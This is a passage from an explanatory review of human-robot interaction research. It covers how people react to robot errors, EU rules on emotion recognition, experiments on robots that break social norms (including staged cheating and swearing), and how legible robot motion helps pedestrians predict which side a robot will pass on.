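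Repeated mistakes changed how people reacted. In the 13 interactions with more than one mistake, people stepped in to help in nine and lost interest in six, for example by looking at their phones or walking away. A robot that monitors faces may therefore get less feedback as its performance gets worse. But when a mistake led to further trouble, reactions often became more explicit. After the robot dropped a capsule, one "Oh no" was followed by an explanation of why the machine wouldn't make coffee.

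A robot's success can also surprise people. Three of the seven people who started repeat interactions reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. One leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. A robot with no record of the earlier failure could easily mistake such a reaction for a sign of a new failure.

People first reacted an average of 18.8 seconds after the mistake became visible, though a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. By then the robot could be on a later step, which makes it harder to work out which action people were reacting to.

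### Why the results differ

People reacted to nearly every mistake at the coffee machine, but raters could barely identify mistakes in the recipe conversations. The researchers at the coffee machine knew when each mistake had happened and looked for a reaction to it, whereas the raters saw a person's behaviour and had to infer whether there had been a mistake. Both results can be right if mistakes usually cause reactions but most reactions have other causes.

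The studies also differed in what people experienced and what evidence was available:

| Setting | Who decided what was a mistake | Did the analysis include speech? | What a mistake cost the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Participants, afterwards | Yes | A delay or a misplaced item |
| Recipe conversations | Participants, after each exchange | No | Almost nothing |
| Failure videos | Researchers, in advance | No | Nothing |
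| Coffee robot | Researchers, from recordings | Yes | A delay or a cup of hot water |

Speech is probably an important difference, since people can say "you missed it" without changing their expression. Physical failures are also easier to notice than a slightly irrelevant comment about a recipe, and people have more reason to react when they are waiting for a pipe or a coffee. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Repeating the recipe study with sound, and asking some participants for their judgements only at the end, would help separate their effects.

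Research has still covered only a narrow range of settings. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of reactions to failures by medical robots, notes that many studies in this area are small and specific to one domain. The arm's face detector, trained only on assembly, also worked on packing, which is encouraging, but in both tasks one person watched an arm handle objects.

Most of the mistakes in these studies were also task failures rather than breaches of social norms. Janssens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot gave people instructions for building with LEGO. A model could detect the robot's technical failures from people's head and shoulder movements, but it was worse at detecting norm violations. Some people hadn't seen the planned violations as mistakes. Others may hide their annoyance because showing it would also be rude. If so, people's reactions will be least informative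 about norm violations, which matter most for social acceptability.

### Stop, ask or repair

Since many alarms will be false, the robot's response should depend on how much harm that response does when nothing is wrong. A robot arm at a table can usually pause without bothering anyone. A mobile robot may cause trouble by stopping, as the airport cleaning robot did when it blocked a mother and child.

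Asking whether something went wrong takes up someone's attention, but it can give the robot a fairly reliable answer when an alarm is doubtful. In the invented example, a robot that asked after every alarm would find 9 mistakes and ask 99 needless questions. If it instead tried to repair every apparent mistake immediately, it would undo 99 correct actions, for instance by taking the nuts back out of the right box.

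By asking a question, a robot can also get feedback from people who would otherwise say nothing. One participant in the robot arm study felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it was wrong, and another hadn't planned to report a mistake because the robot might not be able to fix it. The arm asked how the task was going and never mentioned errors, because the researchers didn't want it to seem unreliable.

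To repair a mistake, the robot also has to know what it did wrong. The researchers had planned the arm's mistakes, so it had ready-made recoveries. At the coffee machine, people gave useful details aloud for 58% of the mistakes, so a robot could often get some of the information by listening. Their physical help was less reliable, because some people helped in the wrong way and the robot couldn't recognise what they had done, which caused further errors.

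Nine participants in the robot arm study wanted the robot to take less initiative when, for example, the stakes were high or the recovery was complicated. Some suggested that it ask for help or explain the problem, then talk through the correction. The robot can wait to apologize until the person has confirmed that there was a mistake.

Some mistakes are too serious for the robot to wait for a reaction. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes a system that checks the assumptions behind an instruction before the robot acts. For example, someone might ask a robot to put out a fire with water without realising that the fire involves electrical equipment. The researchers tested how well the system identified such mistaken assumptions in only ten everyday cases. This check can prevent some mistakes that a reaction would reveal too late, but only if the system identifies the right assumption.

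### Legal limits on reading emotions

A robot that monitors faces at work or school may be illegal in the European Union. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to using such a system as well as to putting it on the market (Article 5(1)(f), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 5*). According to the Act's explanatory recital 44 (reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX), these systems are banned because they are intrusive and because workers and students are in a weak position.

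Under recital 18 of the Act, detecting a frown, a smile or a raised voice doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to identify or infer an emotion. The recital doesn't classify pain or fatigue as emotions.

The robot arm would be a hard case. Its face detector classifies muscle movements directly as a "possible mistake", so a manufacturer could argue that it never infers an emotion. A regulator might reply that it is still detecting surprise or annoyance. The safety exception might cover a robot that stops when a worker looks alarmed by its movements, but it would be hard to justify for a robot that has picked up the wrong pipe.

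According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the European Commission's guidelines on the bans treat posture and movement as biometric data, like faces and voices, so a robot can't avoid the ban by inferring workers' emotions from their posture instead. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists examples outside this ban, including inferring emotions from written text and tracking the emotions of a call centre's customers. By the same reasoning, a café robot might be allowed to read its customers' faces but not the barista's, even though the same camera films both. A commercial version of the preschool tutor that adapted to children's expressions would probably be illegal in an EU school.

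The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement rules. It also records that most member states at a consultation saw no need to change the list of banned practices.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to its list of banned AI systems. The new bans took effect on 2 December. The regulation left the ban on inferring emotions in place.

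Where emotion recognition is still legal, whoever deploys it must also inform the people it analyses, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act. McGinley (2026), in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, reports that this kind of transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026, while the rules for high-risk biometric systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

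## Do people accept a robot more when it follows social norms?

People usually accept a robot more when it follows social norms, but how much more is unclear, and some kinds of rudeness seem to make little difference. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers compare a well-behaved robot with a badly behaved one by asking people how much they trusted the robot, enjoyed the encounter or felt uncomfortable. None of these measures is quite the same as acceptance, since someone can enjoy half an hour with a robot and still not want it in their office.

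### A review of 69 studies

The broadest summary is *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction*, the systematic review that grew out of Lawrence's thesis. For the thesis version, Lawrence and Melanie Jouaiti searched five databases in February 2023 for papers that mentioned robots together with norms, etiquette or conventions. They found 3,227 papers, kept 64 after screening and added five that experts suggested. The 69 user studies date from 2006 to February 2023. Lawrence and Jouaiti excluded papers on self-driving cars and papers mainly about moral judgement.

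| Type of norm | Robot follows it | Robot breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 7 | 11 |
| Communication | 4 | 14 |
| Personal space | 5 | 9 |
| Social conduct, such as not littering | 0 | 6 |
| Group norms | 4 | 0 |
| Cultural norms | 4 | 0 |
| Behaviour expected in particular situations | 0 | 4 |
| Performance, appearance, cheating, cognitive biases and ethics | 0 | 10 |

Some studies appear in more than one row, so the entries add up to 78. Fifty of these entries concern how robots move, keep their distance or communicate. Only six concern what most people would call bad manners, such as jumping a queue.

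Lawrence and Jouaiti concluded that people generally see robots that follow norms as more acceptable, trustworthy and effective. In one study, people described a robot as safer, more polite and less awkward when it took the routes they preferred. Four studies found that polite robots made a better impression or got more compliance. A more recent survey, *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), also cites work in which norm violations reduced comfort, trust and acceptance.

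The thesis version of the review describes each result in words and does not pool effect sizes, so it gives no overall estimate of how much following norms helps. A large effect among 12 people can count for as much as a small effect among 200. Pooling would be difficult because the studies used different robots, norms and questionnaires.

It is also not always clear which robot is following the norm. In one study, people found a robot more natural and friendly when it encouraged them to start an interaction. Lawrence counts this as following a norm in the results chapter, but as breaking one in the discussion, because people expect robots to let them take the lead. Both readings are reasonable, but if researchers decide what the norm is after seeing what people like, robots that follow norms will always be popular.

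Results are most clearly mixed for navigation. Three studies found that robots that showed better manners, such as by keeping to the right or asking to get past, seemed more socially intelligent or were more accepted. Two others found that following norms did not always make a robot seem more socially intelligent. One of these was by a group including Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, whose "institutions" assign norms to roles. In another study, a robot that kept an exaggerated distance from people seemed more intelligent but not more likeable.

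One possible reason is that people easily miss it when a robot follows a norm. They can notice a robot asking permission to pass, but a robot that leaves an extra 20 cm may just seem to be driving. If so, following norms mostly helps a robot avoid criticism and earns it little praise.

### The scavenger hunt

*The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception of and Trust* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) first reported the scavenger-hunt experiment, and Lawrence's thesis describes it more fully. The researchers recruited 62 people but lost two people's data to technical problems, leaving 30 in each group.

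Each person played against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, in a laboratory full of household and office objects. The person and the robot had five turns each to find a particular object. Participants believed they would earn $2 for every object they found, though everyone received the same payment. They also believed the robot was fully autonomous, but two hidden operators helped run the robot and the game.

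The robot played its first turn properly in both groups. In the experimental group, it then broke a norm in each of its other four turns, always in this order:

1. It said that it couldn't reach its object, then rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" out of the way.
2. It ran out of time and kept searching through half of the participant's next turn.
3. It made a loud noise when it found its object, although the researchers had asked for quiet because of sound-sensitive work nearby.
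4. It couldn't find its red cup, so it took a similar one from the participant's tray. The participant's score fell by $2.

In the control group, the robot gave up and returned to its waiting place when the boxes blocked its way or its time ran out.

| Measure (possible range) | Well-behaved robot | Norm-breaking robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to rely on the robot (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
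| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.933 |
| User experience (8–40) | 30.45 | 28.97 | 0.195 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the robot's behaviour had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the norm-breaking robot lowered trust and enjoyment and raised discomfort. But the researchers tested six outcomes, and a strict correction would divide the threshold by six, to about 0.008, leaving only the effect on discomfort significant.

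The effect on discomfort was also the largest. If the scores follow bell curves, a random person from the experimental group would report more discomfort than a random person from the control group about 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They would report lower trust 64% of the time and lower enjoyment 65% of the time. But average discomfort stayed below the middle of its scale, and people who had just watched a robot take their cup still rated their enjoyment at 35 out of 45. They had volunteered for a robot experiment and expected to enjoy it, so people who meet such a robot at work may be less forgiving.

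Participants did not rate the norm-breaking robot as significantly less competent. This makes sense because the robot announced what it was doing, so ramming the boxes looked deliberate, and it achieved its goal.

In the videos, people talked more and showed more anger, surprise and amusement when the robot misbehaved. One participant was annoyed that the robot had taken the cup and made fun of them, while another found the collision with the boxes funny. These mixed reactions may partly explain why the two robots scored almost the same for warmth.

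A faulty pulse sensor and other technical problems left usable physiological data from only 25 people. The researchers compared the robot's turns with four minutes of reading and four minutes of *Fruit Ninja*, a fast tablet game. In the experimental group, skin conductance peaked more often during all four violations than during reading. In the control group, skin conductance did not differ significantly between reading and the same four turns. Heart-rate variability showed a similar pattern, but its differences from reading were not significant. These tests compare each group with its own baseline, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups.

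### Bad manners or a lost game?

The violations also changed who won. The norm-following robot could find at most three of its five objects, because one was behind the fragile boxes and another wasn't in the room, so participants usually beat it. The norm-breaking robot could score all five and often won by a single object.

People tend to enjoy a game less when they lose, especially if they think losing costs them money. Some of the difference in enjoyment, and perhaps in trust and discomfort, may therefore come from the game's result rather than the robot's manners. The result may also explain some of the rise in skin conductance.

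Losing probably doesn't fully explain participants' reactions. If they had judged the robots only by results, they should have been more willing to rely on the one that got its objects, but they were less willing. They also objected to behaviour that didn't affect the score, such as the noise.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could add a polite robot that wins and a rude robot that loses. If people distrusted the rude loser and not the polite winner, manners would be the cause of the distrust. A task without a winner would also help. *Designing for Difference* (2025) uses videos in which a person and a robot always do the same task while the robot's behaviour varies. The antisocial robot starts by putting the non-fridge items from the shopping on its own side of the table.

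The scavenger hunt also can't show which of the four violations lowered trust, because participants filled in the main questionnaires after experiencing all four. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that people expect robots to follow both injunctive and descriptive norms, but the theft alone could have produced most of the difference in trust.

### Cheating gets attention, not approval

Other researchers have used rock-paper-scissors, which makes cheating easy to stage. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people each play 30 rounds against a Nao robot controlled by a hidden person. The robot did something unusual the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. The players were split into four groups of 20. In one group, the robot changed its hand gesture and claimed to have won. In the other three, it swore, insulted the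 player's skill or, as a control, said it needed to stretch its hand.

All three violations drew more emotion than the hand stretch. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating drew more anger, confusion and surprise.

The researchers also measured what share of each person's words came in the two unusual rounds. If people spoke the same amount in every round, those two of the 30 rounds would contain 6.7% of their words.

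| Robot's behaviour | Average share of words in the two rounds |
|---|---|
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |
| Swore | 10.1% |
| Insulted the player | 15.1% |
| Cheated | 35.5% |

Only cheating led to significantly more talk than the hand stretch. Yasuda and colleagues adapted an earlier experiment by Elaine Short and colleagues, which also found that people spoke more to a robot that cheated.

More talking can be a bad sign, although researchers often call it engagement. People talk more to a driver who has just hit their car, for example. Participants rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than each of the others, so a designer who maximised conversation would end up with a robot that people didn't trust. A loss of trust may not affect how people speak at all. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* mentions a study in which a robot's failures lowered the trust people reported without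 changing how they spoke.

A robot's rudeness may be funny only when it is rare. The insulting robot delivered one insult twice in 30 rounds. *The Effects of an Impolite vs. a Polite Robot Playing Rock-Paper-Scissors* compared a robot that made polite remarks with one that made rude, defiant remarks, and people found the polite robot more likeable and engaging. This result is preliminary because the study had only 12 participants.

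### Does breaking a norm make a robot seem to have a mind?

Perceived agency is how far people see a robot as acting on its own intentions. It matters for acceptance because people are more likely to blame a robot for behaviour they think it intended. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether breaking norms raises or lowers perceived agency.

In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, people's written answers described the robot as an agent with beliefs, intentions or desires more often when it cheated than when it stretched its hand. Swearing and insults had no significant effect. Frazier, McCurry and colleagues found the opposite in *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, where people saw more agency in a robot that followed norms than in one that broke them, and trusted the norm-following robot more. Lawrence describes a third study, by Joanna Korman and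 colleagues, in which following norms was at least as likely as breaking them to make people attribute mental states to a robot.

The type of violation may explain much of the disagreement. A robot that changes its gesture just after losing has an obvious motive, but dropping litter may be the result of a weak grip. Korman's participants watched videos of a robot dropping litter, cutting into a queue or behaving badly around a lift, and according to Lawrence, they tended to dismiss the violations as unintended or implausible. Frazier and colleagues used the same videos.

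An experiment by Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues, summarised by Yasuda and colleagues, supports this explanation. The robot sometimes cheated to win and sometimes cheated to lose or tie. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win. It broke the rules in every case, so rule-breaking alone does not explain the difference.

The studies also measured perceived agency differently. Short and colleagues took the number of words people spoke as a sign of it, while Yasuda and colleagues also had coders judge written answers. Someone who shouts "No fair!" may believe that the robot wanted to win, or may just be annoyed.

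### Are people stricter with robots or with humans?

Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) compared a human player directly with a robot in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*. They analysed answers from 179 people who watched videos of either a human or the robot Nao playing the board game *Battleship*. Each person watched one honest game and one in which the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. They then rated the player from 1 to 7.

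| Player | Trustworthiness: honest | Trustworthiness: cheating | Intelligence: honest | Intelligence: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.38 | 1.88 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Robot | 5.63 | 2.36 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

Cheating reduced trust in the robot almost as much as trust in the human, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people judged the robot against what they expected of robots, and that cheating seemed surprisingly clever for a robot.

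Trust dropped by more than half of the scale, compared with about a tenth in the scavenger hunt. This doesn't show that videos provoke stronger reactions than real robots, because the studies differed in other ways. Ullman's participants saw both versions of the player, which made the contrast obvious, while participants in the scavenger hunt met only one version of the robot. The measures of trust also differed. Ullman's trustworthiness score included ratings of fairness and honesty, but participants in the scavenger hunt said whether they would rely on the robot in future, and someone who thinks a robot cheats at games can still trust it to carry a box.

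Lawrence describes two live studies with different results. Michiel Joosse and colleagues found that people compensated less, for better or worse, when a robot approached them in a way that broke norms than when a human did. Kerstin Haring and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly to a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors than to a human who did, and rated the robot as less warm and less competent.

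Both results could be right. Someone who stands too close may be threatening or flirting, and people may not suspect a robot of either. Cheating spoils the game whoever does it, and people also don't expect it from a machine. If this explanation is correct, people will tolerate some intrusions from a robot that would offend them from a person, but they will be no more lenient about unfairness.

People may also judge a robot more harshly for breaking norms when it is on their side. Lawrence's review includes an experiment that found this "black sheep effect", which also occurs when people judge members of their own group. In nearly all the cheating studies, the robot was an opponent. A robot that works for a family or a hospital ward is more like a teammate, so these studies may underestimate how much its misconduct would bother people.

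### Swearing, on video and in person

Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) tested a milder violation, swearing, in three experiments reported in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* A wheeled robot with one arm made small mistakes, such as knocking over a cup. After each mistake it stayed silent, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore. The researchers expected swearing to improve people's impressions of the robot, because earlier research had found that people more readily forgive robots that seem to have emotions.

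The first two experiments used videos, and every participant saw all three versions. Among 76 American students, a mild remark and swearing both made the robot seem warmer and more competent than silence did. Compared with a mild remark, swearing made the robot seem funnier and made people feel closer to it, but also raised discomfort and made the robot less likeable. Among 98 American adults with an average age of 39, swearing again raised discomfort and lowered likeability, and it had no significant advantage over a mild remark.

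In the third experiment, which was live, the robot bumped into a table while handing gift bags to 52 people on a university campus. Each person met only one version of the robot, which either swore, said "Oops" or said nothing. The researchers found no significant difference between swearing and "Oops" on any measure. In interviews, 35% of those who heard the robot swear mentioned discomfort, compared with 41% of those who heard "Oops" and 33% of those who heard nothing.

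The setting may not explain why swearing caused significantly more discomfort on video but not in person. The live robot used a milder swear word, because a religious one had upset some of the video participants. When the researchers left out the videos with the religious word, swearing no longer caused significantly more discomfort among the students, though it still did among the older adults. The live groups also had only 17 or 18 people each, too few to detect anything but a large difference, and nobody in them could compare the versions. The live study's null result is useful evidence against a strong dislike of swearing robots, at least on an American campus, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

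In all three experiments, whether the robot said anything after a mistake mattered more than whether it swore. About 22% of the people who met the silent robot didn't realise that it had made a mistake. The live robot seemed funnier and easier to relate to when it swore or said "Oops" than when it stayed silent. "Oops" is the better choice for designers because it has most of the benefits of swearing with less risk of offending someone.

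### What people mind most

In Lawrence's scavenger hunt, only the two violations that directly disadvantaged participants, the lost time and the stolen cup, bothered them at more than 4 out of 7 on average. The damaged boxes didn't disadvantage them but still affected how they saw the robot. Ullman's viewers lost nothing either, but their trust in the cheating robot fell sharply.

Personal loss therefore seems to affect how upset people get, but they can judge a robot's character even when they have lost nothing themselves. This matters in public places, where most people who see a robot violate a norm are bystanders. A robot that pushes past one person in a queue may annoy that person and also lose the trust of the people watching.

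Severity must matter too, but the scavenger hunt is a poor test of how much. Average severity ratings rose with each violation, from the boxes to the theft. The order was the same for everyone, so ratings may have risen because the later violations were worse, because people were losing patience, or because they remembered the recent violations better. Varying the order between participants would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

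The studies of swearing show the effect of severity more clearly, because people reacted differently when a single word changed. The robot made the same kinds of mistake in every version, but people reacted worst to the religious oath. A planner that assigned one penalty to all swearing would miss this difference, just as one penalty for all interruptions would treat a cough and a speech alike.

### Would people get used to it?

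In most of these experiments, people met a misbehaving robot once or watched it for a few minutes. Novelty may explain some of their amusement and some of the intelligence they attributed to a cheating robot. Ullman and colleagues suggest testing this with repeated encounters.

The novelty of a rude robot may fade quickly. Yasuda and colleagues noticed somewhat weaker reactions the second time their robot swore or insulted the player, and suggest that the exact repetition made it seem more robotic. Five of the seven people who returned to Stiber and colleagues' coffee machine tended to stop filming the robot. That robot was making mistakes, not breaking social norms, but people might lose interest in a rude robot in the same way.

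People may become more or less accepting of a robot that breaks norms as they lose interest in it. They might stop noticing its bad manners, or they might stop finding them funny and notice only the inconvenience. The second outcome seems more likely when the violations cause people trouble, given how poorly trust recovers after repeated mistakes. Lawrence lists the effect of repeated violations as a question for future research. Researchers could study it by putting a polite robot and a rude one in similar offices for several months, then letting the staff decide whether to keep them.

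## Does following norms make a robot easier to predict?

Norms help strangers predict one another. Anyone who sees a queue at a café knows where the next customer will stand, without knowing anything about that customer. If a robot follows the same norms, people should be able to predict it too. That would be a reason for it to follow them even when breaking them would offend nobody. How well this works depends on whether people need to guess the robot's route or its intent.

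A predictable robot moves as people expect, and a legible one makes its intent clear. In symbols, the robot picks the motion that maximises

- P(motion | intent) to be predictable
- P(intent | motion) to be legible

where P(A | B) is the probability that an observer would give to A after learning B. Researchers settled on this pair of definitions more than a decade ago, and recent work such as *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) still uses it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

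P(intent | motion) is proportional to P(motion | intent) × P(intent)

The last term, P(intent), is how likely the observer thought each intent was before the robot moved. A norm can affect both factors on the right, because people who know the norm have expectations about how a robot with a given intent will move and which intents are likely.

### Reaching for one of two objects

Predictability and legibility can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. People expect it to reach in a straight line, but for most of the way that line could lead to either one. If the robot's hand swings wide early, away from the other object, people can tell sooner which one it will take, although the route is longer and less predictable.

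Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, scored robot movements for predictability and legibility. They assume that observers expect efficient movement, so a path's predictability score is e^(−C), where C increases as the path becomes less efficient. The legibility score is the probability that an observer would give to the true goal at each moment, averaged over the movement with more weight on the early part.

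Suppose that probability is 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 at four moments of the straight reach, and 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 at the same moments of the curved one. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach has a legibility score of 0.64 and the curved one 0.84.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their scores on 432 people recruited online, who watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the path in the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The curved path helped people identify the goal sooner and more reliably. The straight path better matched people's expectations, except with HERB. The differences were small.

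For the exception, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to push against the other object. A robot can't match people's expectations if everyone expects something different. A norm gives people the same expectation, which is the best reason to think following one would make a robot more predictable.

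In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people a dot taking increasingly roundabout paths to its goal. Exaggerating the path helped people identify the goal sooner, but only up to a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited C, so that the robot makes its motion as legible as possible without straying too far from what people expect.

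The robot may also be able to choose its early moves so that people can predict the rest. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) suggests that a robot with a choice of two passages should take the narrower one, because there are fewer ways to go through it. The paper reports that people collaborated better with a robot that planned its tasks to be predictable in this way than with one that planned only for efficiency.

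### A walker's belief about the robot

Unlike someone watching a robot reach for a bottle, someone who meets one in a corridor usually knows where it is going, since there is only one way to go, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested which kind of intent a robot should signal in this situation.

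Their planner includes a model of what a pedestrian believes. Each possible intent has a cost, which is low if the robot's movement so far fits that intent well. With two passing sides, the pedestrian's belief that the robot will pass on the right is

e^(−C_right / λ) / (e^(−C_right / λ) + e^(−C_left / λ))

λ measures the pedestrian's inattention. Suppose the robot has started to veer right, so that going right has a cost of 1 and going left a cost of 3. With λ = 1, the pedestrian's belief that the robot will go right is 0.88. With λ = 4, for someone reading a message on their phone, it is only 0.62. As λ grows, the belief approaches 0.5, the value at which the pedestrian learns nothing from the robot's motion.

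The pedestrian's belief depends on the difference between the two costs, divided by λ. To give the distracted pedestrian the same belief of 0.88, the robot would have to raise the difference from 2 to 8, for example by veering much further to the side. It may not have room to do that in a narrow corridor.

The planner adds legibility to its total cost as a soft constraint, alongside progress and collision avoidance. It plans three seconds ahead and rewards movements that would raise the pedestrian's belief in the robot's true intent. It weights the reward for the first step of the plan ten times as heavily as the reward for the last, so the robot signals early.

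### Five ways to pass someone

Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long in their laboratory. Forty-five people, mostly students in their early twenties, walked back and forth to put stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot kept coming the other way at 0.33 m/s. Everyone met the robot under five strategies, in varying order:

- With no signal, the robot only made progress and avoided collisions.
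- With destination signalling, it moved so as to make clear which end of the hallway it was heading for. The clearest way to do this was to drive straight at it, which is also the most predictable route.
- With random-side signalling, it steered towards a point to the left or right of its destination. The software picked the side at random and kept to it for the whole encounter.
- With adaptive-side signalling, it steered towards whichever side the person seemed less likely to take, and changed its choice if the person's path changed.
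- Social Momentum, an older method, also adapts. Two people passing each other turn slightly around the point between them, and the direction of the turn shows which side they are passing on. The robot favoured movements that strengthened whatever turn had already begun.

Participants rated the robot's competence on the RoSAS scale, introduced earlier. The researchers also measured how early each encounter stopped being a potential collision. At every moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the potential collision as resolved once that distance rose above 0.8 m and stayed there until the two had passed each other.

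| Strategy | Competence (1–9) | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Random side | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

At the average speeds in the study, the person and the robot were still about 2.3 m apart along the hallway 1.63 s before closest approach. With no signal, they were only about 40 cm apart along the hallway by the time it was clear that they would pass at a comfortable distance, and with destination signalling, about 12 cm. Participants complained that the destination-signalling robot ignored where they were.

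The destination-signalling robot shows that predictability isn't always useful. Anyone who knew where it was going could have predicted its route, but it was still the worst robot to share a hallway with. It signalled something people already knew, which didn't help them make the decision they faced.

The two strategies that adapted to the person's movement received the highest ratings. Random-side signalling resolved conflicts about as early as adaptive-side signalling, but people rated the robot no more competent with it than with no signal. They apparently judged the robot by whether it took account of them as well as by how early they could see what it was doing.

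These gains may not reflect greater legibility, for two reasons. First, participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and their ratings did not differ significantly between strategies. However, the destination is obvious in a hallway, so a question about the passing side might have produced a different result. Second, Goyal and colleagues turned to the timing measure only after the ratings had shown no difference.

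The other reason is that the timing measure doesn't record what people thought the robot would do. A robot that moves aside early increases the predicted gap on its own, even if the person isn't watching it. In the table, the robot that resolved conflicts earliest also did the most to avoid them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the robot getting out of the way rather than from people reading its intent. A better test would stop the encounter halfway and ask the person which side the robot was about to take.

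### Did the robot just keep to the usual side?

Many places have a convention about which side to pass on. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* found that participants avoided each other to the right in over 95% of encounters in a virtual corridor in Switzerland, compared with 81% in an earlier experiment in a real corridor in France. Japanese pedestrians tend to keep left, according to *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density*. A signalling robot might do well only because it ends up on the side people expect.

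Goyal and colleagues counted how often the person and the robot passed on the usual side. Across all strategies, the pair did so in 69% of encounters, so there was a convention. But they followed it most often under the two strategies with the worst coordination, destination signalling (81%) and no signal (76%). With random-side signalling, they followed it in 51% of encounters, yet conflicts ended almost a second earlier than with no signal. Early signalling therefore mattered more than ending up on the usual side.

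The 51% also suggests that people followed the robot's lead. If they had kept to their usual side regardless of what the robot did, the figure would have been closer to 80%. However, the hallway was only 2 m wide, so people who met the robot on their usual side may have had little choice but to switch.

The comparison doesn't show that conventions are useless, because none of the five robots signalled the usual side early every time, which is what a designer who cared about the norm would want. A robot that gave no signal wasn't really following the convention. It drove more or less down the middle, and the person stepped to their usual side at the last moment.

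Bayes' rule gives an idea of how such a robot might perform. The pedestrian model used in the hallway has no term for conventions, but Dragan and Srinivasa's more general version includes P(intent), where one would fit. Suppose people in a building pass on the right 80% of the time, and a pedestrian expects the same of robots. If the robot then signals a side as strongly as in the earlier example, the pedestrian's belief in the side it is really taking is as follows:

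| Pedestrian | No convention | Robot takes the usual side | Robot takes the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive (λ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Distracted (λ = 4) | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

By this calculation, conventions matter most when people aren't paying attention, because they then rely more on what they expected in advance. When the robot takes the unusual side, a distracted pedestrian still thinks it will probably take the usual one, and may walk into its path. The convention helps an attentive pedestrian only a little, since they can still tell which way the robot is going when it breaks the convention.

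The calculation depends on people expecting robots to share their convention, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction*, people who had to avoid a mobile robot went right 43% of the time, not significantly different from an even split. Perhaps they treated it as an obstacle rather than a fellow pedestrian. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors*, a study in Japan, found that people who commented on a robot's route hardly ever mentioned traffic rules or the customary side. But people often follow such habits without thinking, so their comments may not show what they would do.

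The 69% figure from the hallway suggests that people brought at least some of their habit to encounters with a robot. An experiment could measure how much this helps by adding one robot that always signals the usual side and another that always signals the opposite side. An easier first step would be to take the encounters with random-side signalling and compare those in which the robot happened to pick the usual side with those in which it didn't.

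### When people aren't looking

Goyal and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 45 new people, who listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. The robot used Social Momentum, adaptive-side signalling or no signal. The task distracted people enough to slow them from 1.11 to 0.96 m/s, and they reported about twice as much mental demand on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire as people in the original experiment.

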